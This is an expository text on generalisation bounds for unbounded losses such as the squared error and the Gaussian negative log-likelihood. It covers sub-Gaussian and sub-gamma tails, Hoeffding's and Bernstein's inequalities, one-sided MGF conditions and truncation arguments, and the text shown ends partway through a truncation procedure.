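# Unbounded losses in generalisation proofs: sub-Gaussian tails, truncation and failure probabilities

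## What a generalisation proof needs from the loss

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how well a trained model will do on data outside its training set. It relates the model's average loss on the training examples, which anyone with the data can compute, to its expected loss on a new example, which depends on an unknown distribution. Many of these bounds hold only if the loss stays between two fixed limits, or if its large values are about as rare as those of a Gaussian variable. The squared error and the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, both standard losses in regression, usually meet neither condition.

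### Risk and the generalisation gap

A learning algorithm takes a training set and returns a hypothesis w, a rule that maps an input to a prediction. For a neural network, w is the full list of weights. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives the example of medical records that contain two biological markers and a label for the presence of a disease, where the hypothesis predicts the disease from the markers. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how well w predicts on one example z = (x, y), with input x and label y, and smaller values are better. For the medical records, the loss can be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. In regression, where y is a real number, the usual losses are the squared difference and the absolute difference between prediction and label.

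Suppose the training examples z₁, …, zₙ are independent draws from one distribution. The population risk R(w) is the expected loss of w on a fresh draw from that distribution. The empirical risk R̂(w) is the average of ℓ(w, z₁), …, ℓ(w, zₙ). The generalisation gap is R(w) − R̂(w), which is positive when the model does worse on new data than on its training data. Since nobody can compute R(w), a theorem has to bound the gap from above. Adding that bound to the empirical risk gives an upper bound on the population risk.

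If w does not depend on the training data, the expected empirical risk equals the population risk R(w), but the empirical risk on any one training set can still be far from R(w). For example, if the loss is ten million on one example in a million and 0 on all the others, the population risk is 10. A training set of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing no high-loss examples, in which case the empirical risk is 0. The proof therefore needs an assumption about the tail of the loss, that is, about how much probability lies far from the mean.

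A finite variance is enough for a bound. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap is at most √(Var/(nδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where Var is the variance of the loss. The dependence on n is fine, but the dependence on the failure probability δ is poor. The factor √(1/δ) is 4.5 for δ = 0.05 and 1,000 for δ = 10⁻⁶. If the loss has tails like a Gaussian's, the corresponding factor is √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is 2.4 for δ = 0.05 and 5.3 for δ = 10⁻⁶. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reserve the term "high-probability" for bounds with this logarithmic dependence. Very small failure probabilities are common because a proof that has to cover M hypotheses at once typically allows each a failure probability of δ/M and adds these up (the union bound). For a million hypotheses, this makes Chebyshev's bound 1,000 times larger, while the logarithmic bound at δ = 0.05 grows by a factor of 2.4.

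### The moment generating function and the Chernoff bound

The moment generating function (MGF) of a random variable X is the function t ↦ E exp(tX). Because the exponential grows quickly, the MGF is finite at a positive t only if large values of X are very rare. For a standard Gaussian variable, the MGF is exp(t²/2), which is finite for every t. For the Laplace distribution with parameter 1, whose tails fall off like exp(−u), it is 1/(1 − t²) when |t| < 1 and infinite otherwise. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues mention a Pareto distribution with variance 3/4 and the lognormal distribution, which has finite moments of every order. Both have an MGF that is infinite at every positive t.

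A bound on the MGF gives a bound on the tail through Markov's inequality: a non-negative variable Y satisfies P(Y ≥ k) ≤ E[Y]/k for every k > 0. Choose t > 0 and apply this to Y = exp(t(X − EX)) with k = exp(tu). Since Y ≥ k exactly when X − EX ≥ u, the result is

P(X − EX ≥ u) ≤ exp(−tu) · E exp(t(X − EX)).

The left side does not contain t, so we can choose the t that minimises the right side. This gives the Chernoff bound, which is tighter than one might expect from its short proof. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a similar lower bound holds for averages of independent variables.

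The log-MGF of the centred variable, ψ(t) = log E exp(t(X − EX)), is convenient because the MGFs of independent variables multiply when the variables are summed, so their log-MGFs add. The gap R(w) − R̂(w) is large when the training losses are small relative to R(w), so an upper bound on the gap uses the log-MGF of −ℓ at positive t, which equals the log-MGF of ℓ at negative t.

### Sub-Gaussian losses and Hoeffding's lemma

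A variable X is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if

log E exp(t(X − EX)) ≤ t²σ²/2 for every real t.

A Gaussian variable with variance σ² satisfies this with equality. For other variables, the smallest possible variance factor can exceed the variance but can never be less than it, as comparing the two sides near t = 0 shows. Substituting the condition into the Chernoff bound gives the exponent t²σ²/2 − tu, which is smallest at t = u/σ². The tail bound is then P(X − EX ≥ u) ≤ exp(−u²/(2σ²)). The same bound holds for the lower tail because the condition also covers negative t.

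Conversely, Rigollet and Hütter (2023) show in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that a variable with these two tail bounds satisfies a sub-Gaussian bound on its MGF, but their proof gives a variance factor of 8σ². The two descriptions are therefore equivalent up to constants, and a calculation with actual numbers should use the MGF bound for as long as possible.

Averaging is where n enters. Let X̄ be the average of n independent copies of X. Each copy contributes ψ(t/n), and the n contributions add up:

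n · ψ(t/n) ≤ n · (t/n)² σ²/2 = t² (σ²/n)/2.

The average is therefore sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ²/n. The basic argument uses the independence of the training examples only in this step.

Which losses are sub-Gaussian? Every bounded one is, by Hoeffding's lemma: if X lies in [a, b], then ψ(t) ≤ t²(b − a)²/8 for every real t. The proof that Rigollet and Hütter give rests on a change of distribution. For a given t, multiply the probability of each value x by exp(tx) and divide by E exp(tX), so that the total is 1 again. Under this exponentially tilted distribution large values of X are more likely than before if t is positive, and less likely if t is negative. Differentiating ψ twice shows that

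- ψ′(t) is the mean of X under the tilted distribution, minus EX;
- ψ″(t) is the variance of X under the tilted distribution.

Tilting keeps all the probability inside [a, b]. Every point of [a, b] is within (b − a)/2 of the midpoint, and a variance is at most the expected squared distance from any fixed point. The variance of the tilted distribution, ψ″(t), is therefore at most (b − a)²/4 for every t. Since ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = 0, integrating twice gives ψ(t) ≤ t²(b − a)²/8.

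Comparing the lemma's bound with t²σ²/2 gives a variance factor of (b − a)²/4. This is the smallest factor that can be guaranteed from the range alone. A variance factor is never smaller than the variance, and a fair coin with values −1 and +1 has range 2 and variance 1, which equals the factor the lemma gives.

The bound for one hypothesis now takes two lines. Let the loss of w lie in [a, b]. The gap has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with variance factor (b − a)²/(4n), so the probability that it reaches u is at most exp(−2nu²/(b − a)²). Set this equal to δ and solve for u: with probability at least 1 − δ,

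R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This is Hoeffding's inequality. For a loss in [0, 1], 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right side is 0.0122.

The result holds for a w fixed before the data are drawn. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives it in the same way for a loss between 0 and C and warns that it does not apply to the hypothesis with the smallest training loss. That hypothesis depends on all n examples, so its losses on them are no longer independent draws with mean R(w). If the algorithm chooses from M hypotheses listed in advance, a union bound extends the proof to the chosen hypothesis, with ln(M/δ) replacing ln(1/δ). For a million hypotheses, the figure of 0.0122 rises to 0.0290. Neural networks have infinitely many hypotheses, and the theorems that deal with them, including PAC-Bayes bounds, replace ln M with another measure of complexity.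 Most of these theorems still require a bound on the loss's log-MGF. Hoeffding's lemma cannot provide one when the loss has no upper limit, because b − a is then infinite.

### Sub-gamma losses and Bernstein's inequality

The Laplace distribution is not sub-Gaussian, since its MGF is infinite for |t| ≥ 1. Near zero, though, its MGF behaves well, and a weaker condition makes use of that. A variable X is sub-gamma with variance factor v and scale c if

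log E exp(t(X − EX)) ≤ t²v/(2(1 − ct)) for every t between 0 and 1/c.

For small t this is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ² = v. As t approaches 1/c the right side goes to infinity, so the condition allows the MGF to go to infinity there too. The Laplace distribution satisfies it with c = 1 and v = 2, its variance. The standard example is the chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables.

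The condition restricts only positive t, so it controls only the upper tail. This is why *Concentration Inequalities for Markov Jump Processes* (2022) adds "on the right tail" to the definition. A theorem that bounds the gap from above needs the condition for −ℓ, so *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) states its sub-gamma assumption for R(w) − ℓ(w, z).

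Averaging n independent copies divides both parameters by n: the variance factor becomes v/n and the scale c/n. With the best choice of t, the Chernoff bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average exceeds its mean by at most

√(2v ln(1/δ)/n) + c ln(1/δ)/n.

The first term is what a Gaussian variable with variance v would give. The second comes from the heavier tail and shrinks like 1/n, so it matters little for large samples.

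Bernstein's inequality is this statement with the parameters filled in. Suppose the loss lies in [a, b] and has variance Var. For p ≥ 2 its p-th central moment is then at most Var · (b − a)^(p−2) in absolute value. Put these moments into the power series of the exponential, use p! ≥ 2 · 3^(p−2), and sum the geometric series that results. Both ℓ and −ℓ turn out to be sub-gamma with variance factor Var and scale (b − a)/3, so for a fixed hypothesis, with probability at least 1 − δ,

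R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ √(2 Var ln(1/δ)/n) + (b − a) ln(1/δ)/(3n).

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a version with larger constants. It has ln(2/δ) in both terms, because they bound both tails, and a factor of 2 instead of 1/3.

Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of the loss. Its proof replaces the variance of the tilted distribution with the largest variance possible on [a, b], at every t. Bernstein's inequality starts from the actual variance, ψ″(0), and its scale parameter accounts for any growth in the tilted variance as t moves away from 0. This makes Bernstein's bound considerably smaller when the loss is nearly always close to its mean and only rarely large. For a classifier that errs on 1% of examples, with loss 0 or 1, the variance is 0.0099, against a maximum of 0.25 for variables in [0, 1]. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Bernstein's bound is 0.0025, about a fifth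 of Hoeffding's 0.0122. For a classifier that errs half the time, the variance is at its maximum, so the first term of Bernstein's bound equals the whole of Hoeffding's, and the second term makes Bernstein's slightly worse. In practice the variance is as unknown as the risk, so empirical versions of the inequality estimate it from the sample and have somewhat larger constants.

### Differences of convention

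Anyone who combines results from several papers should check what each means by "the sub-Gaussian constant". Rigollet and Hütter use σ², which they call the "variance proxy", while other texts use σ. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) puts a variable in [a, b] in the class SubG((b − a)/2), and *Distributional regression* (2024) writes "β-sub-Gaussian" for variables whose averages have the tail bound 2 exp(−nt²/(2β²)), so that β² is the variance factor. Some texts instead quote the whole coefficient of λ² in the exponent of the bound on the moment generating function at λ, which for a bounded variable is (b − a)²/8. The formula shows which convention a paper uses, and a quick test is to apply it to a fair coin with values ±1, whose variance factor should be 1.

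Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe a loss with range [a, b] as "(b−a)²/2-sub-Gaussian", which would make the coin's constant 2. However, the inequality they derive is Hoeffding's with the correct constant, which corresponds to (b − a)²/4, so it is safe to use. A misplaced square, (b − a)²/2 instead of ((b − a)/2)², would explain the label.

Rigollet and Hütter call a variable sub-exponential with parameter λ if its log-MGF is at most t²λ²/2 for |t| ≤ 1/λ. Such a variable is sub-gamma with variance factor λ² and scale λ. In the literature on heavy tails, "subexponential" means nearly the opposite, that the tails decay more slowly than any exponential.

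A larger constant can also come from a loose step in the proof. For a loss in [a, b], Germain and colleagues bound the log-MGF of the gap, at argument λ, by λ²(b − a)²/(2n), four times the λ²(b − a)²/(8n) that Hoeffding's lemma gives. In their appendix, they correctly note that R(w) − ℓ(w, z) lies between a − b and b − a, then apply the lemma to that interval, which has width 2(b − a). But R(w) is a constant for a given hypothesis, so the difference lies between R(w) − b and R(w) − a, an interval of width b − a. Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, use this narrower interval and get the constant with the 8.

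The larger constant is valid but makes the bound looser. In one of Germain and colleagues' bounds, the term (b − a)²/2 is not divided by n. Their experiment crops the loss to the range [1, 4], so this term is 4.5, and the whole bound takes values between 5.8 and 6.4. With the sharper constant, the term would be 1.125.

### The running example

One regression problem will serve as the example from here on. Its assumptions are those of Germain and colleagues, which Shalaeva and colleagues also adopt. The input x is a vector of d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is

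y = w*·x + ε,

where w* is an unknown vector of coefficients and ε is Gaussian noise, independent of x, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The model has a coefficient vector w of its own. For an input x it predicts a whole distribution for the label, a Gaussian with mean w·x and standard deviation s. Its loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (Gaussian NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the density that the predicted distribution has at the actual label:

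ℓ(w, (x, y)) = ½ log(2πs²) + r²/(2s²), with prediction error r = y − w·x.

For a fixed s, this loss is the squared error rescaled and shifted by a constant, so results for either loss carry over to the other.

The numbers come from the synthetic experiment of Germain and colleagues: d = 20 input coordinates, a vector w* of length ½, noise variance τ² = 1/9, and a model with s² = 2. They set δ = 0.05 and increased the training set from 10 examples to a million. The model's standard deviation of 1.41 is more than four times that of the noise. With these values the loss is 1.27 + r²/4, which is at least 1.27 but has no upper limit, since r can be any real number.

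## Finding out which tail the loss has

You can find out which tail a loss has by fixing a hypothesis, working out the distribution of its loss, and computing the MGF. A sample of losses cannot replace this calculation, because the average of exp(tℓ) over a finite sample is finite for every t, even when the expectation is infinite. In the running example, the calculation takes a few lines because the prediction error is Gaussian.

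### The MGF of the Gaussian NLL

Fix w. The prediction error is r = y − w·x = (w* − w)·x + ε. Both terms are Gaussian with mean 0 and they are independent, so r is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance

v(w) = ‖w − w*‖² + τ².

If each input coordinate had variance σₓ² instead of 1, the first term would be σₓ²‖w − w*‖², which is the form that Shalaeva and colleagues use. Now write r as √v(w) times a standard Gaussian variable Z. Subtracting the mean of the loss removes the constant ½ log(2πs²) and leaves

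ℓ − Eℓ = (κ/2)(Z² − 1), with κ = v(w)/s².

The number κ is the ratio of the model's actual mean squared error to its assumed variance. It is 1 when the assumed variance is correct and larger than 1 when the model is overconfident. In the experiment of Germain and colleagues, where s² = 2, κ is 0.056 for the true coefficients w = w* and 0.18 for the hypothesis w = 0. Both values are well below 1 because the assumed variance is far too large.

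The MGF of Z² is a Gaussian integral. For any number a, E exp(aZ²) is the integral over z of exp(−(1 − 2a)z²/2)/√(2π). If a < ½, the integrand is an unnormalised Gaussian density with variance 1/(1 − 2a), and the integral equals (1 − 2a)^(−1/2). If a ≥ ½, the integrand does not decay and the integral is infinite. Setting a = tκ/2 and taking logarithms gives the log-MGF of the centred loss:

ψ(t) = −tκ/2 − ½ ln(1 − tκ) for t < 1/κ, and ψ(t) = ∞ for t ≥ 1/κ.

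A sub-Gaussian variable has a finite MGF at every t. The Gaussian NLL is therefore not sub-Gaussian, whatever the values of w and s.

It is sub-gamma, however. With u = tκ, the power series of the logarithm gives ψ(t) = ½(u²/2 + u³/3 + u⁴/4 + …). For u between 0 and 1, replacing all the denominators by 2 can only increase the sum, and the resulting geometric series gives

ψ(t) ≤ t²κ²/(4(1 − tκ)) for 0 < t < 1/κ.

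This is the sub-gamma condition with variance factor κ²/2 and scale κ. *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011) uses the same series for weighted sums of squared Gaussian variables. Neither parameter can be smaller, because the variance factor must be at least the variance of the loss, which is κ²/2, and a scale below κ would require the MGF to be finite at some t beyond 1/κ, where it is infinite.

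The Gaussian NLL produces large losses far more often in practice than a sub-Gaussian loss would. When κ = 1, the loss has variance ½. A sub-Gaussian variable with variance factor ½ exceeds its mean by 5 or more with probability at most exp(−25), about 10⁻¹¹. The Gaussian NLL exceeds its mean by 5 or more when Z² is at least 11, which has probability 0.0009, so a training set of 10,000 examples contains about nine such losses on average.

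### The lower tail is sub-Gaussian

An upper bound on the gap R(w) − R̂(w) uses ψ(t) only for negative t, where the logarithm causes no trouble.

As in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma, ψ″(t) is the variance of the loss under the exponentially tilted distribution. Tilting turns Z into a Gaussian variable with variance 1/(1 − tκ), so

ψ″(t) = κ²/(2(1 − tκ)²).

At negative t the tilted variance is below κ²/2. Integrating twice from 0 gives

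ψ(t) ≤ t²κ²/4 for every t ≤ 0.

The lower tail is therefore sub-Gaussian with variance factor κ²/2. This is the best possible factor because it equals the variance of the loss. At every positive t, however small, the tilted variance exceeds κ²/2, so the same integration gives ψ(t) > t²κ²/4 and the quadratic bound fails.

The Chernoff bound for the average of n losses now gives, for a fixed w and with probability at least 1 − δ,

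R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ κ · √(ln(1/δ)/n).

For n = 10,000, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right side is √(ln 20/10,000), about 0.0173. This direct bound doesn't require truncating the loss. It is also fairly tight, since the value that the gap exceeds with probability exactly 5% is 0.0116, from the chi-square distribution.

Some proofs do need the upper tail. To show that a learned hypothesis is nearly as good as the best one, for example, a proof usually has to rule out that the best hypothesis had unusually high losses on the training set. The sub-gamma condition then gives

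R̂(w) − R(w) ≤ κ · √(ln(1/δ)/n) + κ ln(1/δ)/n.

With the same numbers this is 0.0176, only slightly more than before. For n = 10, the smallest training set in Germain and colleagues' experiment, the bounds are 0.55 for the lower tail and 0.85 for the upper tail.

Several general theorems assume the one-sided condition. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) constrains the log-MGF of −ℓ only at positive arguments. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) likewise constrains only what it calls the left-side moment.

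Authors sometimes lose track of the argument's sign. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) computes the log-MGF for a sum of d squared Gaussian errors and correctly restricts the quadratic bound to negative arguments. In *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023), Wu, Manton and colleagues study the one-dimensional version, in which the algorithm estimates the mean of a Gaussian distribution by the sample average. Their appendix proves the quadratic bound for negative arguments and then concludes that the loss is sub-Gaussian, although their definition requires the inequality for all real arguments. In the main text they state the inequality for positive arguments too, where it is false. Their upper bound on the expected generalisation gap still holds because it uses the inequality only for negative arguments, but a lower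 bound would not follow.

A proof that works on the correct side can still lose a constant factor. Shalaeva and colleagues work with the squared error r², for which κ becomes 2v(w). Writing v for v(w), they find that the exact MGF of the gap at λ > 0 is exp(λv)/(1 + 2λv/n)^(n/2), and then bound its logarithm by 2λ²v²/n. The integration above gives a bound of λ²v²/n, which is half as large.

### Any loss with a lower limit

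The light lower tail does not depend on Gaussian data. Suppose only that ℓ ≥ 0 and that E[ℓ²] is finite. Then

E exp(t(Eℓ − ℓ)) ≤ exp(t² E[ℓ²]/2) for every t > 0.

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) gives a proof that uses two elementary inequalities.

1. For x ≤ 0, eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x²/2. The two sides agree at x = 0, and the derivative of the right side minus the left is 1 + x − eˣ, which is never positive. The difference therefore decreases to 0 as x rises to 0, so it is at least 0 for all x ≤ 0.
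2. Put x = −tℓ, which is at most 0 because the loss is nonnegative, and take expectations: E exp(−tℓ) ≤ 1 − tEℓ + t²E[ℓ²]/2.
3. Since 1 + a ≤ eᵃ for every a, the right side is at most exp(−tEℓ + t²E[ℓ²]/2). Multiplying both sides by exp(tEℓ) gives the claim.

For a fixed hypothesis and n independent examples, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ √(2 E[ℓ²] ln(1/δ)/n).

This result is surprisingly strong for so weak an assumption, because its dependence on δ is logarithmic, unlike that of Chebyshev's inequality. It covers losses whose MGF is infinite at every positive t, such as a loss with a Pareto distribution of variance 3/4.

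The bound loosens as the second moment grows, and computing it requires a known upper limit on that moment. The earlier loss, which is ten million on one example in a million and 0 otherwise, has a second moment of 10⁸. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is therefore 245, which is correct but of little help when the population risk is 10.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* points out that the raw second moment, which is the variance plus the squared mean, can be much larger than the variance. Part of this excess is easy to remove by first subtracting the largest known lower bound from the loss, which does not change the gap. For the Gaussian NLL with s² = 2 and κ = 1, applying the inequality directly to the loss gives 0.047 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Subtracting ½ log(2πs²) = 1.27 first reduces this to 0.021, not far above the 0.0173 of the exact calculation. For a model with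 s below 0.40, the subtraction is necessary because ½ log(2πs²) is negative and the loss can be too.

The variance cannot replace the second moment in general. A loss that is 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise has variance 0.0099. At t = 5 the log-MGF of Eℓ − ℓ is 0.86, whereas a variance factor of 0.0099 would bound it by 0.12.

### One factor for each hypothesis or one for all

So far w has been fixed, but κ depends on it:

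κ(w) = (‖w − w*‖² + τ²)/s².

In the running example, a coefficient vector at distance 10 from w* has κ = 50, and its direct bound at n = 10,000 is 0.87 instead of 0.0173. If w can be any vector, κ(w) has no upper limit. Every hypothesis has a lower tail that is sub-Gaussian with some factor, but no single factor works for all hypotheses.

Theorems that cover many hypotheses at once often need a single factor that works for all of them. The definition in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* requires that for every w some function ψ bounds the log-MGF. Read literally, this lets ψ vary with w, but the theorem that follows uses one ψ for all hypotheses. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* assumes that the supremum of E[ℓ²] over all hypotheses is finite, and says this holds, for example, when the loss is sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential. That is true only if the means and tail parameters are bounded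 across all hypotheses. In the running example, every hypothesis has a sub-exponential loss, but the supremum is infinite.

The excess loss, the loss of w minus the loss of the best hypothesis, makes the difference especially clear. Wu and colleagues consider it in their mean-estimation problem, where the data Z are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The excess squared loss is

(w − Z)² − (μ − Z)² = (w − μ)² − 2(w − μ)(Z − μ).

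For fixed w this is linear in Z, so it is Gaussian, with variance 4(w − μ)²σ². If w is a Gaussian variable W independent of Z, the last term is a product of two Gaussian variables, and both of its tails decay only exponentially. Wu and colleagues conclude that the excess loss is sub-Gaussian with variance factor 8σ⁴/n, but their inequality holds only when n exceeds a threshold that grows with the argument η of the MGF. For any given n, their formula for the MGF becomes infinite once |η| is large enough. Their final bound uses only values of η near −0.35/σ², where the inequality holds, so this does not affect their rate.

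We can get a common factor by restricting the hypotheses. Since w* has length ½, requiring ‖w‖ ≤ 1 gives ‖w − w*‖ ≤ 1.5, so κ(w) is at most 1.18 in the running example. The direct bound for each such hypothesis is then at most 0.0204. PAC-Bayes theorems instead keep κ(w) as a function and average over a prior.

A third kind of condition lets the range of the loss depend on the hypothesis. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) describes one version, in which the loss of each w has its own finite maximum over all examples. It notes that when the loss is bounded, the resulting bounds shrink more slowly than the standard ones. Gaussian regression does not satisfy this condition either, because r can be arbitrarily large for every w.

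### When the model also learns its standard deviation

Many regression models learn s along with w, and the loss ½ log(2πs²) + r²/(2s²) then has no lower bound over the set of hypotheses. As s approaches 0, the loss tends to minus infinity on an example with r = 0 and to plus infinity on every other example.

This can happen in the running example. With 20 coefficients and 10 training examples, a linear model can fit all the labels exactly. Letting s go to 0 then sends the empirical risk to minus infinity and the population risk to plus infinity, so no finite bound on the gap can hold for all s at once. The constants show the same problem even for the true coefficients w*:

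| Stated standard deviation s | Lower limit of the loss | κ | Direct bound, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.056 | 0.00096 |
| 0.333 | −0.18 | 1 | 0.0173 |
| 0.1 | −1.38 | 11.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | −3.69 | 1,111 | 19 |

The second row is the correct standard deviation of the noise. A model whose standard deviation is a tenth of a unit instead of a third is overconfident by a factor of 3.3 in standard deviation and 11 in variance, so its bound is 11 times larger.

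A neural network often outputs a different standard deviation s(x) for each input, which can make the population risk infinite even for a single fixed hypothesis. Suppose the network predicts with the true coefficients w* and outputs s(x) = |x₁|, where x₁ is the first input coordinate. The loss then contains ε²/(2x₁²). Since x₁ is Gaussian, its density is positive near 0, so 1/x₁² has infinite expectation. The population risk is therefore infinite, even though the network's predictions are the best possible.

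A floor s(x) ≥ s_min prevents all of this. The loss is then at least ½ log(2πs_min²) for every hypothesis, so subtracting this constant makes all the losses nonnegative. When s does not depend on x, the factor κ(w) is at most v(w)/s_min². The floor does not bound the loss from above, because r remains unbounded, and v(w) still depends on the coefficients. The modeller also has to choose s_min before seeing the data.

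### Why squaring makes the tail heavier

Gaussian noise is a convenience in these calculations. Suppose that the prediction error X has mean 0 and is merely sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ². Its square exceeds u exactly when |X| exceeds √u, so

P(X² ≥ u) ≤ 2 exp(−u/(2σ²)).

Squaring replaces u² in the exponent with u, so the tail is exponential. For a Gaussian X, the tail does decay at this rate, so sub-Gaussian errors alone cannot guarantee faster decay. Bounded errors give a lighter tail because their squares are also bounded.

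Hsu and colleagues use a neat device that shows the Gaussian case to be the worst one. Let G be a standard Gaussian variable independent of X. Because E exp(aG) = exp(a²/2), we can write exp(ηX²) as the expectation over G of exp(√(2η)·G·X). Now take the expectation over X first, holding G fixed. By the sub-Gaussian condition it is at most exp(ησ²G²). Averaging over G gives

E exp(ηX²) ≤ E exp(ησ²G²) = (1 − 2ησ²)^(−1/2) for 0 ≤ η < 1/(2σ²),

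which is exactly the value for a Gaussian variable with variance σ². There is one catch for anyone who wants a statement about the centred loss. The inequality compares X² with σ², and σ² can be larger than the mean of X². For an error with a variance factor well above its variance, this difference does not shrink as n grows.

Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, describe the same effect through moments. The p-th root of E|X|ᵖ grows at most like √p for a sub-Gaussian variable and at most like p for a sub-exponential one, so squares and products of sub-Gaussian variables are sub-exponential. The paper defines the sub-Gaussian norm as the largest value over p of this root divided by √p, and the sub-exponential norm as the largest value of the root divided by p. For centred variables, it shows that the variance factor is at most 8e, about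 21.7, times the square of the sub-Gaussian norm. For a standard Gaussian variable this gives 13.8 instead of the true value of 1, which makes a bound 3.7 times larger. The norms are good for finding out which class a loss belongs to, but the MGF is better for calculating a bound.

### Other common losses

Several unbounded losses are in common use. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists the squared error, the absolute error, the Huber loss and the cross-entropy. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For a label y = ±1 and a score w·x, the logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

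The following table assumes a fixed hypothesis and sub-Gaussian data, with a linear prediction or score in every row but the last.

| Loss | Upper tail | Lower tail |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | sub-Gaussian | sub-Gaussian |
| Huber loss | sub-Gaussian | sub-Gaussian |
| Logistic loss | sub-Gaussian | sub-Gaussian |
| Squared error, or Gaussian NLL with fixed s | sub-exponential | sub-Gaussian |
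| Cross-entropy with arbitrary probabilities | no guarantee | sub-Gaussian if the second moment is finite |

The first three losses grow at most linearly. Maurer and Pontil treat the absolute error and the Huber loss together in linear regression with unbounded data, because both change by no more than the error does. The logistic loss differs from ln 2 by at most |w·x|, so for standard Gaussian inputs its variance factor is at most a constant times ‖w‖². The factor depends on the hypothesis for these losses too.

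If the error Z is standard Gaussian, the absolute error |Z| is sub-Gaussian with variance factor exactly 1. The MGF of |Z| is exp(t²/2) · 2Φ(t), where Φ is the distribution function of Z. *Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) writes this with the error function and bounds its logarithm by t²/2 for t ≤ 0. That bound is for the uncentred loss, but a bound on the generalisation gap needs the loss with its mean subtracted. The same bound holds for the centred loss, for both signs of t, because ln(2Φ(t)) is concave and so lies on or below its tangent at 0, which is t·E|Z|. Subtracting t·E|Z| from the log-MGF therefore leaves at most t²/2.

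Cross-entropy has no such guarantee because its definition does not limit how small the probability assigned to the correct class can be. If a model gave that class probability exp(−exp(x₁²)), its loss would be exp(x₁²), which has infinite expectation when x₁ is a standard Gaussian variable. Whether a real classifier's loss has a light tail depends on how its scores grow with the input as well as on the distribution of the data.

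## Restricting inputs and losses to a bounded region

Truncation is the usual way to apply a theorem for bounded losses to an unbounded loss. It involves choosing a region of inputs and labels where the loss is bounded, showing that all n training examples probably lie in it, and cutting the loss off outside it. For the Gaussian NLL, truncation loosens the bound only slightly if the final step uses a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, which would loosen it a great deal.

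### What "sub-Gaussian with high probability" can mean

Sub-Gaussianity is a property of a distribution. It bounds the MGF, which is an average over all possible examples, so it cannot hold for some outcomes and fail for others. Authors sometimes summarise a truncation argument by calling the loss "sub-Gaussian with high probability", which makes no sense taken literally. Careful definitions name the distribution. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) assumes that, for any w, the loss ℓ(w, Z) is sub-Gaussian under the distribution of Z. Germain and colleagues define the property "under a prior π and a data-distribution", so both the hypothesis and the example are random.

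An event of tiny probability can make the MGF infinite. Suppose the loss ℓ is r²/2, with r standard Gaussian, and take t = 1. The outcomes with |r| ≤ 5.39 contribute 4.3 to E exp(tℓ). The remaining outcomes have total probability 7 × 10⁻⁸, but their contribution is infinite.

The phrase can be given a precise meaning in three ways, and they allow different conclusions.

A loss that lies in [a, b] on the good event is sub-Gaussian conditional on that event, by Hoeffding's lemma. If the event requires each example separately to lie in a fixed region, the examples are still independent and identically distributed after conditioning. A theorem for bounded losses then applies, but it bounds the conditional mean of the loss instead of R(w). If the event constrains the examples jointly, for example by limiting the average norm of the inputs, conditioning makes them dependent and the theorem no longer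 applies.

The phrase can also refer to the truncated loss, which is a different random variable under the original distribution. This loss is bounded, so it is sub-Gaussian without any qualification. "High probability" then describes only the event that the truncated and original losses agree on all n training examples. *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (2026) takes this approach. No truncation occurs on its "safe event" S, so the proof can replace the original functions with the truncated ones in the empirical loss. It then bounds P(A ∩ S) for an unwanted event A, without conditioning on S. This is convenient for data from a single trajectory, because conditioning on later states staying bounded would change the distribution of the earlier steps.

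Finally, a task or hypothesis may be random, with a loss that is sub-Gaussian with probability 1 − δ. If the task is drawn first and the training examples are then drawn from it, we can apply a theorem to each task with a sub-Gaussian loss and add δ to the failure probability. This does not work for a theorem that averages the MGF over tasks. *PACOH* (2020), which concerns learning from several related tasks, applies Markov's inequality to an expectation over tasks, datasets and hypotheses drawn from a prior. If the MGF is infinite for even one task in a million, this expectation is infinite. Hypotheses without sub-Gaussian losses are easier to handle because we can exclude them from the prior before seeing the data, for instance by requiring ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

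### The procedure

The truncated loss is the easiest of these to work with. The proof splits the total failure probability δ into δ₁, for examples that fall outside the region, and δ₂, for the concentration inequality applied at the end.

1. Choose limits on the input and the label that a single example violates with probability at most δ₁/n.
2. Add up these probabilities over the n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ₁, every training example lies within the limits. This union bound does not require independence.
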